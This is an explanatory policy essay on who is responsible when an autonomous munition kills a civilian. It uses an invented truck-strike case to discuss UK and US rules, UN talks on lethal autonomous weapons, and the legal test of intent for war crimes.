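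The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, sets out many such duties. One is to **define the operating conditions**, which engineers call the operational design domain. The ministry warns that AI cannot be expected to work reliably outside this domain and may make errors inside it. For the munition in the truck case, the definition would need to cover terrain, season, weather, camera angle and the vehicles likely to be present, including civilian ones. The evidence that engineers had met this duty would be a written definition clear enough for the commander to compare with her map and tell whether it covered the farmland.

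The company wrote no such statement. If it had written "deserts only" and the army had flown the munitions over farmland anyway, much of the blame would have shifted to the army.

The engineers must then **choose and document training data** that suit those conditions. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the data should have four properties:

- *Relevant*: the data fit what the system is supposed to do.
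- *Complete*: they cover the range of situations it will meet.
- *Balanced*: rare things appear often enough for the model to learn them.
- *Accurate*: the labels are right, and the sensors resemble those on the finished system.

The desert images were incomplete and probably unbalanced. Recovery trucks are rare, so a collection that matched their share of traffic might contain too few for the classifier to learn to recognize them.

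To show that they had met this duty, the engineers would need a record of where the images came from, how many there were for each terrain and type of vehicle, and what was missing. They did record the mix of images, which is more than some developers do, but recording it did not make the data suitable. They had noticed the central fault in the case, and they neither corrected it nor restricted the classifier to deserts.

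Data can also go out of date. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) mentions an allegation that a US strike on a school in the Iran war relied on old data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. If so, the fault lay in information about a target rather than in training images, but somebody still had a duty to check that the data was still accurate.

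### What a clean test proves

Engineers must **test in realistic conditions and state the error rates**. JSP 936 requires tests across the whole operating domain, including its boundaries and unusual but realistic cases. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely outside that domain. A separate group checks the model with data reserved for that purpose, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes their own test may raise its score without improving the model.

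Realistic trials for the attack in the truck case would have needed green fields, trees, farm machinery and recovery trucks.

A single accuracy figure, like the one the procurement official read, can hide a serious problem. Suppose a test includes 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them recovery trucks, and the classifier gets every recovery truck wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is still 98%. Engineers should report separate error rates for each terrain and type of vehicle. They should also report missed tanks separately from trucks mistaken for tanks, because the first error loses a target and the second may kill a civilian.

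Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

A classifier that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row about once in twenty attempts. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this limit approximately, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

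A commander who hears only that the system "passed 300 out of 300" would probably not guess that the chance of a wrong strike with twelve munitions could still be 11%, as calculated earlier.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. Three hundred pictures of the same few vehicles, taken on one flight, amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials, because whatever makes the classifier right about one picture will probably make it right about the next.

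Above all, the result applies only to conditions like those tested. Three hundred error-free trials in a desert do not put an upper limit on the error rate over farmland. The tester ran no trials with recovery trucks, so the classifier could misidentify every recovery truck and still have produced the same results.

Small tests are worth doing because they expose large faults much more easily than they prove safety. Ten clean trials with recovery trucks would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. But if the classifier mistook half of all recovery trucks for armoured vehicles, it would have had only about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. Testing it on an afternoon's photographs of one borrowed truck in several fields might have revealed the problem, even though the photographs would not have been fully independent trials.

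The UK Ministry of Defence sometimes allows a team to argue that an AI system performs at least as well as whatever it replaces. This is a reasonable standard if the team has measured the human error rate in the same conditions. The team also needs to check who suffers from the errors, because a classifier could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but misclassify civilian trucks more often.

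### Screens, limits and logs

Engineers must **design displays that a user can understand under time pressure**. JSP 936 requires teams to involve users in developing and testing a system, and to work out how to divide tasks between people and the machine. It also recommends measures of uncertainty that users can understand.

The best evidence would come from a rehearsal in which engineers give real operators twelve video feeds and ten seconds for each alert, plant some wrong labels and count how many the operators catch. Anyone who calls the operator a safeguard should know this number. If 5% of labels are wrong and operators catch a fifth of those, 4% of the proposed attacks are mistakes that the operators miss. With this result, the company in the truck case could have changed the screen, given the operator more time or stopped relying on him.

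**Limits and a shut-off** keep a system within the conditions its engineers have tested. The ministry mentions limits on place, time and function. Besides staying unarmed outside approved terrain, the munition could disarm itself after two hours.

Someone also has to decide what the munition does when it receives no signal. The engineers in the truck case could have made it break off the attack instead of going ahead, though that would have meant losing some tanks.

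A shut-off must also work when the enemy is jamming the radio. Testers should cut the link during flights and record whether each munition breaks off its attack and how long it takes, because successful tests without jamming are poor evidence of control.

**Logs** let an investigator find out what happened. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a design for command software that records which version of a model was running, what rules it triggered, what people did and what resulted. Engineers can test their logs by giving an outsider the record of a practice attack and asking for a full account of the attack. Munitions usually destroy their own memory on impact, so they have to transmit their records beforehand, which a weapon without a radio link cannot do.

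### Warning users, retesting and reporting faults

Engineers must also **tell users what the system cannot do**. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of a training tool for British defence projects, illustrates this with a dog left with a neighbour. The owner leaves a note about the dog's food and favourite toy but forgets to mention that it dislikes postmen. If the dog bites a postman, the neighbour is accountable, but the owner shares the accountability because they left out something important.

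The company's technical annex listed where the classifier's data came from, and a very careful reader might have worked out that the list included no farmland. A useful warning would have said, "We have not measured errors on farmland. Do not use this classifier there." Sparrow thinks that a manufacturer's warning can transfer responsibility to the buyer, but surely only if the buyer can understand it and act on it.

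Some organisations now use standard documents for this purpose. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes templates in a handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre. A *model card* briefly records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a *system card* does the same for the larger system around it. To check that a commander understands a weapon's limitations, an army could ask her, before she uses it, to name the conditions in which it might fail. Her answer would be better evidence than a signed delivery note, which would prove only that someone sent the card.

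Engineers must **retest after every significant change**. A model that learns from new examples can lose abilities, which engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*. If the company trained the classifier on thousands of new farmland images, it would have to retest it in deserts as well as on farmland. A new camera or processor can also change the results. The evidence of retesting is a test report for the exact version the army is flying.

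A system can also become less reliable without any change to its software. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well may fail six months into use because its surroundings or the enemy's behaviour have changed. Moving the munitions from a desert to green fields was such a change and should have prompted new tests.

Finally, engineers must **report faults in service**. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance and to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. If a second army had bought the same munition, the company would have to warn it as soon as it learned why the truck was destroyed. To do that, the company would need to know who was using which version. The evidence would be a dated fault record showing when the company learned of the problem, whom it told and what they did.

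Armies have reason to keep faults in autonomous systems secret, because an enemy could exploit them. This justifies warning other users confidentially, but not withholding the warning. A company may never hear about a fault if its contract does not require the customer to report it. CSIS finds that British contracts do not yet reflect the duty to monitor AI in use.

### Rules for the people who build and buy

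A *weapons review* is the main legal check before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their findings, so outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough a review was.

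Lawyers cannot do this review without evidence from engineers. If nobody has measured how often a munition mistakes trucks for tanks, the lawyers cannot say whether an army could use it lawfully near civilians. In the truck case, they might have approved the munition for empty desert and required another review before anyone used it elsewhere. Galliott suggests strengthening these reviews if manufacturers fail to regulate themselves.

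JSP 936 goes into more technical detail, but it is ministry policy, not law. The public version is 1.1, from November 2024, and the ministry has committed to reviewing it at least every two years. Part 2, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to the training tool's *Supporting Resources* page.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure someone checks its AI projects. The riskiest projects go to one of the ministry's most senior officials and, in exceptional cases, to ministers. When a project passes to another organisation, the officer there must understand and accept the risk. This might have led someone to compare the annex, the trial report and the commander's plan, provided they knew enough to do so.

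The policy requires teams to keep training, test and verification data separate ("must"), but only recommends that they show the data are complete ("should"). A project could therefore treat the main fault in the truck case as merely a departure from good practice. However, the policy also requires teams to test across the operating domain, so the tests should still have revealed the fault if the team had included farmland in that domain.

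The ministry describes much of the policy as an ideal end state because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examine practical difficulties in applying it in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson were still calling for mandatory testing and more transparency.

The IEEE Standards Association, part of a professional body for engineers, published a framework in 2024 that covers human decisions throughout the lifecycle of autonomous defence systems. The framework is not legally binding, but it can help a company identify the decisions it makes long before an operator makes any. SIPRI's study on retaining human responsibility starts from the law on breaches and stresses that investigators must be able to trace a weapon's behaviour back to the people involved. Armies need both approaches, because investigators will have little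 to trace if a company does not record its design decisions.

### Refusing to do the work

Forge thinks every engineer should refuse to design weapons. Galliott wants manufacturers to let their engineers refuse certain projects without fear of reprimand, but he also argues that refusing can be wrong when the public has endorsed the work and needs it done.

Even someone who agrees with Galliott about this should accept that engineers may refuse to certify claims they have no evidence for. Suppose a manager had asked an engineer in the truck case to certify the classifier for farmland. The engineer could be willing to build weapons and still refuse to sign, because she had no evidence that it worked there. A duty to help defend a country does not include a duty to make false claims about its equipment.

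Her refusal might not stop the sale, since the manager could find someone else to sign. But she would have given the manager a clear warning, so the manager could not later claim ignorance. JSP 936 tells defence organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe raising problems. An engineer who expects to lose her job for speaking up has a partial excuse for staying silent, and whoever created that expectation bears much of the blame for her silence.

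### May a supplier limit how an army uses its product?

Companies can refuse too, or sell a system on the condition that the buyer does not use it for certain purposes. In 2026 such a condition led to a long dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, ordered officials to put "any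 lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February.

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California states that President Trump and Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, telling all federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defence contractors from any business with it, even non-military business.

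Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her finding of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning the government was punishing the company for its speech. In August the court ruled for Anthropic again and called the government's record "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

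On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national security risk. The ruling left the restrictions on Claude in Pentagon work in place. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

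These rulings concern free speech, procurement law and the government's reasons for its actions. They do not decide whether a supplier should limit military uses of its product. One could believe both that Anthropic was wrong to insist on its terms and that the government was wrong to retaliate.

The main argument for leaving such limits to governments is democratic, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Wei and Shu add that a state remains legally accountable for its military actions, so it should control the rules for its software. They worry that a supplier could change those rules through an update, or gain power over an army by threatening to withdraw its service. They would let armies buy commercial models, provided the state controls the limits, the logs and the final approval, and can easily replace each model. The Washington court raised a related concern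 in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

The case for suppliers' limits starts from the fact that a company contributes to whatever its product does and cannot transfer all its responsibility to a customer by contract. The company may also know about weaknesses that the customer has not discovered. If it promises to allow "any lawful use", it depends on the government's interpretation of the law where the law is disputed. A limit also does not force an army to do without a weapon. In court, Anthropic's side argued that a government dissatisfied with the model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That argument is weaker if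 only one company can supply what the army needs, or if the army has already built its systems around one model.

Suppliers' limits are also fragile protection. A company can loosen its terms, as Anthropic did for national security customers, and a competitor may offer the same service without limits. People who want a lasting restriction on autonomous weapons therefore need a law.

It also matters why a supplier imposes a limit. If the company in the truck case had sold its classifier for use only in deserts, it would have been reporting what it had tested. A government's democratic mandate doesn't change whether the classifier can recognise recovery trucks, so the government would have no good reason to demand that the company remove the warning. If the classifier worked well on farmland but the company objected to the war there, the company would be making a moral judgement. It could still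 decline to sell, but its technical expertise would give it no special authority over how the country should fight.

A ban on autonomous weapons may have both moral and technical reasons, which call for different replies. A government can answer a moral objection by arguing that its policy is right and has public support, but it can answer a technical objection only with tests. An army that insists on using a system outside its supplier's limits therefore takes on the engineer's duty to find out how often the system fails under those conditions.

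## What do current rules require of commanders and operators?

Most of the duties of commanders and operators come from international humanitarian law, which applies to an autonomous munition as it does to a rifle. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main ones. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and they must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must call off the attack.

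Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, but customary law still requires them to distinguish civilians from military targets and to keep civilian harm proportionate.

These general duties don't specify how a commander should verify a target that a machine will choose an hour after launch. States set up a UN Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 to work on such questions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024, the group's chair repeatedly revised a draft called the rolling text. The December 2025 draft shows what the general duties could mean in practice, although states later adopted a different version.

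### Before the launch

A commander needs to understand what the weapon can and cannot do. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) makes the state mainly responsible for ensuring this. States should test the weapon in realistic simulations and train commanders and operators in its limits. The army in the truck case did neither well, but the commander could still feasibly have asked where the trials took place. The operator had less reason to ask, because his instructors had told him the system was reliable. But he knew he would be watching twelve munitions at once, and if he doubted he could, he should have told the commander before the launch.

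She also has to judge whether the attack is lawful. That means judging in advance every strike the munitions might make, so she needs some estimate of their errors. At the invented rates used earlier, twelve attacks would hit an average of 0.12 wrong targets if the classifier errs 1% of the time, and 0.6 if it errs 5%. Neither figure makes the attack unlawful by itself, since she must weigh the expected harm against the value of destroying enemy armour there. But she can't do that properly without some idea of which figure is closer to the truth.

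The December draft contained a stricter rule for this situation, which prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The commander had limited the effects by choosing the area and the time, but she could not anticipate them because nobody had tested the classifier on farmland.

The draft said that an army can restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The number of munitions limits how many wrong strikes can occur. The area and duration determine how much civilian traffic the munitions will encounter. If traffic is spread evenly, halving each side of the commander's box to 2.5 km would reduce those encounters to about a quarter, and halving the flight time as well would reduce them to about an eighth.

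Limiting a weapon to certain types of target helps only if it can recognise them. The army had already limited the munitions to armoured vehicles, but one munition still attacked a truck.

### During the attack and afterwards

Existing law requires feasible precautions, which depend on the situation and do not always include having a person watch an autonomous attack. The crew of Miller's warship may not need to check each shot, but over farmland where families are living, having someone look properly at each vehicle is a reasonable precaution. The commander could have made this possible by giving the operator three munitions instead of twelve.

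The operator must stop an attack once he can see that the target is civilian. That may not have become apparent in the few seconds he had, so he may not have breached this duty. The commander's duty to stop an attack is broader. If a patrol had told her after forty minutes that the enemy armour had left, or that people had come out to harvest, she would have had to recall or disarm the munitions.

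Under the December draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disarm itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone with no radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could satisfy the draft by blowing itself up at the end of its flight, although nobody could have stopped it before then. A commander who launches such a weapon cannot call off the attack, so she needs good reason to think that the facts will not change before impact.

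Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches of the law. A wrong strike caused by an honest mistake may not be a breach, so an army that reported only breaches would learn little about its classifier. The December draft went further and called for ways to investigate and report incidents that *may* involve violations.

In the truck case, the most urgent reason for a report is that other munitions may still be in the air. If the strike came early in the two hours, the operator should have told the commander at once that the target might have been a civilian truck, and the commander should have suspended the rest of the attack until she knew more. A later report should have led other units to stop using the munition over farmland and allowed the engineers to look for the cause.

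### The Pentagon's directive

US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

This does not mean that a human must be in the loop. American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting. A commander can exercise judgement before the launch, as the commander in the truck case did when she chose the area and time. It is harder to say whether her judgement reached an appropriate level, because the directive does not define one.

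The directive requires the armed forces to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see what state it is in, and switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates it must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

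Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of very senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
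- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects in sudden or massed attacks, as the Phalanx does;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment, such as other drones;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

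If the army in the truck case were American, its munition would need both approvals, because it selects its own targets and is not defending anything. A careful reviewer would have asked where the trials took place. Using an approved weapon in a substantially different environment can also require a new review, so the move from desert to farmland might have prompted one.

But if the company made the operator approve each attack, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review, even with the same classifier and the same ten seconds. The exemption therefore applies even where, as here, human approval would add little protection.

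The directive's definitions determine which weapons senior officials must review. They were debated in 2026, when Tan argued that they need no overhaul. A narrower definition would let more weapons avoid senior review, while a broader one could burden officials with reviewing guided missiles that armed forces have used for decades.

The Pentagon can also change its own directive without outside approval. Rules in a statute, such as those a Senate committee proposed in 2026, would bind it until Congress changed them. The Pentagon was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. If its job is not just to get more drones into service, this command could compare trial reports with attack plans, which nobody did in the truck case.

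In 2023 the United States also launched a non-binding Political Declaration on military AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and states that endorse it agree to train users to resist automation bias. Even non-binding commitments have become harder to obtain. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China did not.

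### What the UN experts agreed

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing the contents before anyone decided whether they would be binding.

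The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the group had met formally for thirty days over three years and described the result as a compromise that no single delegation would have chosen.

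The elements begin by defining a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari examines this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that "capable" refers to what a system can do, whatever its main purpose. He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular enemy formation themselves, that is a specific group. If they give the machine a category and the machine identifies which objects belong to it, the system still counts as autonomous. The commander in the truck case gave her munitions a category,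 so they fall within the definition.

Sari thinks the definition is less clear for networks. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program may check it and a distant launcher may fire, and different parts may do these jobs the next day. Sari says people may therefore be unable to tell in advance which combination will count as an autonomous weapon. Software that merely feeds information into an attack might become part of such a weapon, and perhaps need a weapons review. A commander's duty to understand her weapon would also be harder to meet, because she would have to know which software will be part of it on the day she uses it.

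The elements require human judgement and control to ensure that armed forces comply with the law. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that they also specify how people exercise this control, and include measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to preserve responsibility and accountability.

The December draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It stated that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also asked for a responsible chain of human command, understandable screens, training, and ways to investigate incidents. These measures would have addressed most of what went wrong in the truck case, though they left open how much training or control is enough.

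### What changed at the end

Several parts of the text became weaker before its adoption. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph from the December draft under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had, so he left the matter for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

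Another small change in wording would weaken the requirement that people understand a weapon. The chair said that it is difficult to ensure this understanding, so the revised text would only ensure that the weapon can be understood. When he presented the adopted elements, he again referred to a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of these systems. The army in the truck case would have failed the stronger version, since the commander did not understand the munition's weakness. It might argue that it met the weaker one, because the desert images were listed in an annex that she could have asked to see. The weaker version gives her useful protection only if armies read it as a duty to put the information where a busy commander will find it.

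Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. It still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for talks on a new law.

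Shortly before the text was adopted, Türkiye's representative said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also read the word "must" as referring to obligations that each state already has. On that reading, a requirement to conduct weapons reviews would not oblige Türkiye to follow a protocol it has not joined.

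One state's interpretation does not bind the others, but Türkiye was right that the elements are not a treaty. France and Portugal had made the same point while urging other delegations to be flexible. The elements therefore give a Turkish commander no new legal duty. They could still influence her if her army included them in its training and orders, which it could do without a treaty.

### The Red Cross proposals

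The ICRC supported the elements as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additional rules, which it proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

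The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people could be used without a serious risk of breaking the law. Such a weapon might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police might use these weapons, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and that they might spread to armed groups and criminals. It argued again for prohibiting such weapons in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its blog on 3 December.

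The second rule covers objects whose status can change. A tank is a military objective whatever its crew is doing, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops. A machine that recognises buses would have trouble detecting whether the troops had left. Earlier drafts included this rule, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

The rule would have prohibited the attack in Zaporizhzhia if the software was looking for propane tanks at a gas station, because propane tanks are not military by nature. It would not have prohibited the attack in the truck case, because the munitions were supposed to attack armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, and their target profile did not represent people. The driver died because a machine misclassified the truck. Rules on testing, training and limits on area and time, which the ICRC also wanted to keep, are more useful for mistakes like that.

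A ban on targeting people could also be easier to evade than it seems, because soldiers travel in trucks and carry radios. An army could build a weapon that targets trucks or radios and kills the soldiers using them. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would stop some of these evasions, which is a good reason to propose the two rules together.

### Two more years of talks

By early September, more than 70 states had said that the group's text could be a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the Convention among them. Midway through the Review Conference in November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

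That was not enough under the consensus rule. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after a night of negotiations. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. According to the legal news site Jurist, the expert group will develop the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

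The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law governs autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting, it had said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that these weapons could even reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to prevent. It agreed that humans must keep control but wanted each state to choose the methods.

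The states seeking a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria had warned beforehand that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. Britain and China were less definite at the preparatory meeting. Both welcomed the elements and wanted a new mandate that others could accept.

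Russia is right that existing law applies, and its opponents agree. The UN General Assembly has reaffirmed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Russia and its opponents disagree about whether a general duty gives enough guidance. Existing law required the commander in the truck case to take every feasible precaution, but no rule barred her from launching a munition that nobody had tested in comparable terrain. Such a rule would have been much easier for her to follow and for an inspector to check.

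A one-hour limit might be too long over a village and needlessly short over an empty ocean. This supports letting limits vary with the setting, as the December draft did. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that specific rules become outdated, but neither point supports leaving every choice to the state that wants to use the weapon, because that state has the strongest reason to judge its own control sufficient.

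A stronger objection to a treaty is that the leading military powers might not join. In 1997, states dissatisfied with this Convention's rules on anti-personnel mines negotiated a ban elsewhere. Most countries have joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China never have. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would give commanders in many armies clear duties and might make these weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the states that build most of them. Russia opposes moving the discussion to another forum, and Britain prefers to keep it where it is.

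The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended its outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to preserve meaningful human control, and the ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to begin treaty negotiations at once. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

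The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now write an instrument instead of collecting elements for one. But the group will still decide by consensus when the drafting ends, so a single state could prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

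## Who can be held responsible in law when things go wrong?

States have given themselves two more years to draft an instrument, so anyone who took the truck driver's death to court now would have to rely on existing law. A prosecutor could charge the operator, the commander or the engineers. The driver's family could sue the company, or their government could demand reparation from the state whose army launched the munitions. The legal tests differ, so facts that don't support a criminal conviction may still support a claim against the state.

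No court seems to have applied these tests to an autonomous weapon. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reported that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. There appear to have been no prosecutions or judgments since then, up to early December 2026. Any account of how a court would rule is therefore a prediction based on treaties and older cases.

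### The war crime of attacking civilians

An army can kill a civilian without anyone committing a war crime. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to "wilfully" make civilians the object of an attack if this causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, even if nobody is hurt.

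Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets "intent and knowledge" as the general mental element. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the ICC's appeal judges have read this awareness as requiring virtual certainty.

"Wilfully" is wider. According to SIPRI (2022), both the ICRC's commentary on the protocol and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia include recklessness in the term, but not negligence. A reckless person, unlike a negligent one, sees that her conduct may cause harm and takes that risk without justification. Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harm and accepts that it may happen.

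| The commander's state of mind | "Wilfully" (Additional Protocol I) | Article 30 (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to hit civilians | Covered | Covered |
| She is practically certain that the attack will hit civilians | Covered | Covered |
| She sees a serious risk of this and goes ahead without justification | Covered, on the ICRC's reading | Probably not covered |
| She does not see the risk but should have | Not covered | Not covered |

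The third row is disputed. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) holds that the ICC settled the matter in the Katanga case by refusing to base liability on foreseeing or accepting a risk. SIPRI considers it open, partly because the article on war crimes has its own mental requirement, "intentionally", which may differ from the one in Article 30.

The commander in the truck case belongs in the last row. She did not know about the desert trials but should have asked, so she was negligent at worst, and negligence is not a war crime under either treaty.

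If an engineer had instead phoned her before the launch to say that nobody had tested the classifier on farmland, and she had gone ahead because she wanted to finish by evening, she would have been reckless. A court applying the protocol's standard could take the charge seriously, but the charge would probably fail at the ICC. Even at the invented 5% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong strike was about 46%, far below virtual certainty.

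At that rate she would need to launch 90 munitions before the chance of at least one wrong strike reached 99%. A prosecutor could then argue that she knew a wrong strike would happen in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer would answer that she had directed the attack at tanks, and that expecting some incidental harm to civilians is not the same as attacking them. The court might have to consider a different crime under the Rome Statute, launching an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly" excessive harm to civilians.

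### Is it enough to accept a risk?

Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues that the crime of attacking civilians should be read to include some kinds of risk-taking. Someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians acts criminally, but a rule that requires a wish to kill them would not cover this conduct.

Nearly every commander in a war knowingly accepts some risk to civilians, and the law allows it, so a wider rule would have to depend on whether the risk was justified. Judges who know how the attack ended might assess this too harshly. But courts already judge recklessness in other settings, and they could ask what precautions were available and what the commander had been told.

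Bo also thinks that this wider reading would seldom lead to a conviction. In most cases where people work with targeting software, even the lower standard would not be met, because the software changes what they notice and understand. In the truck case, for example, the operator would have been reckless only if he had been aware of a risk that the vehicle was civilian. The classifier had wrongly labelled it as an armoured vehicle, and that error gives him a defence.

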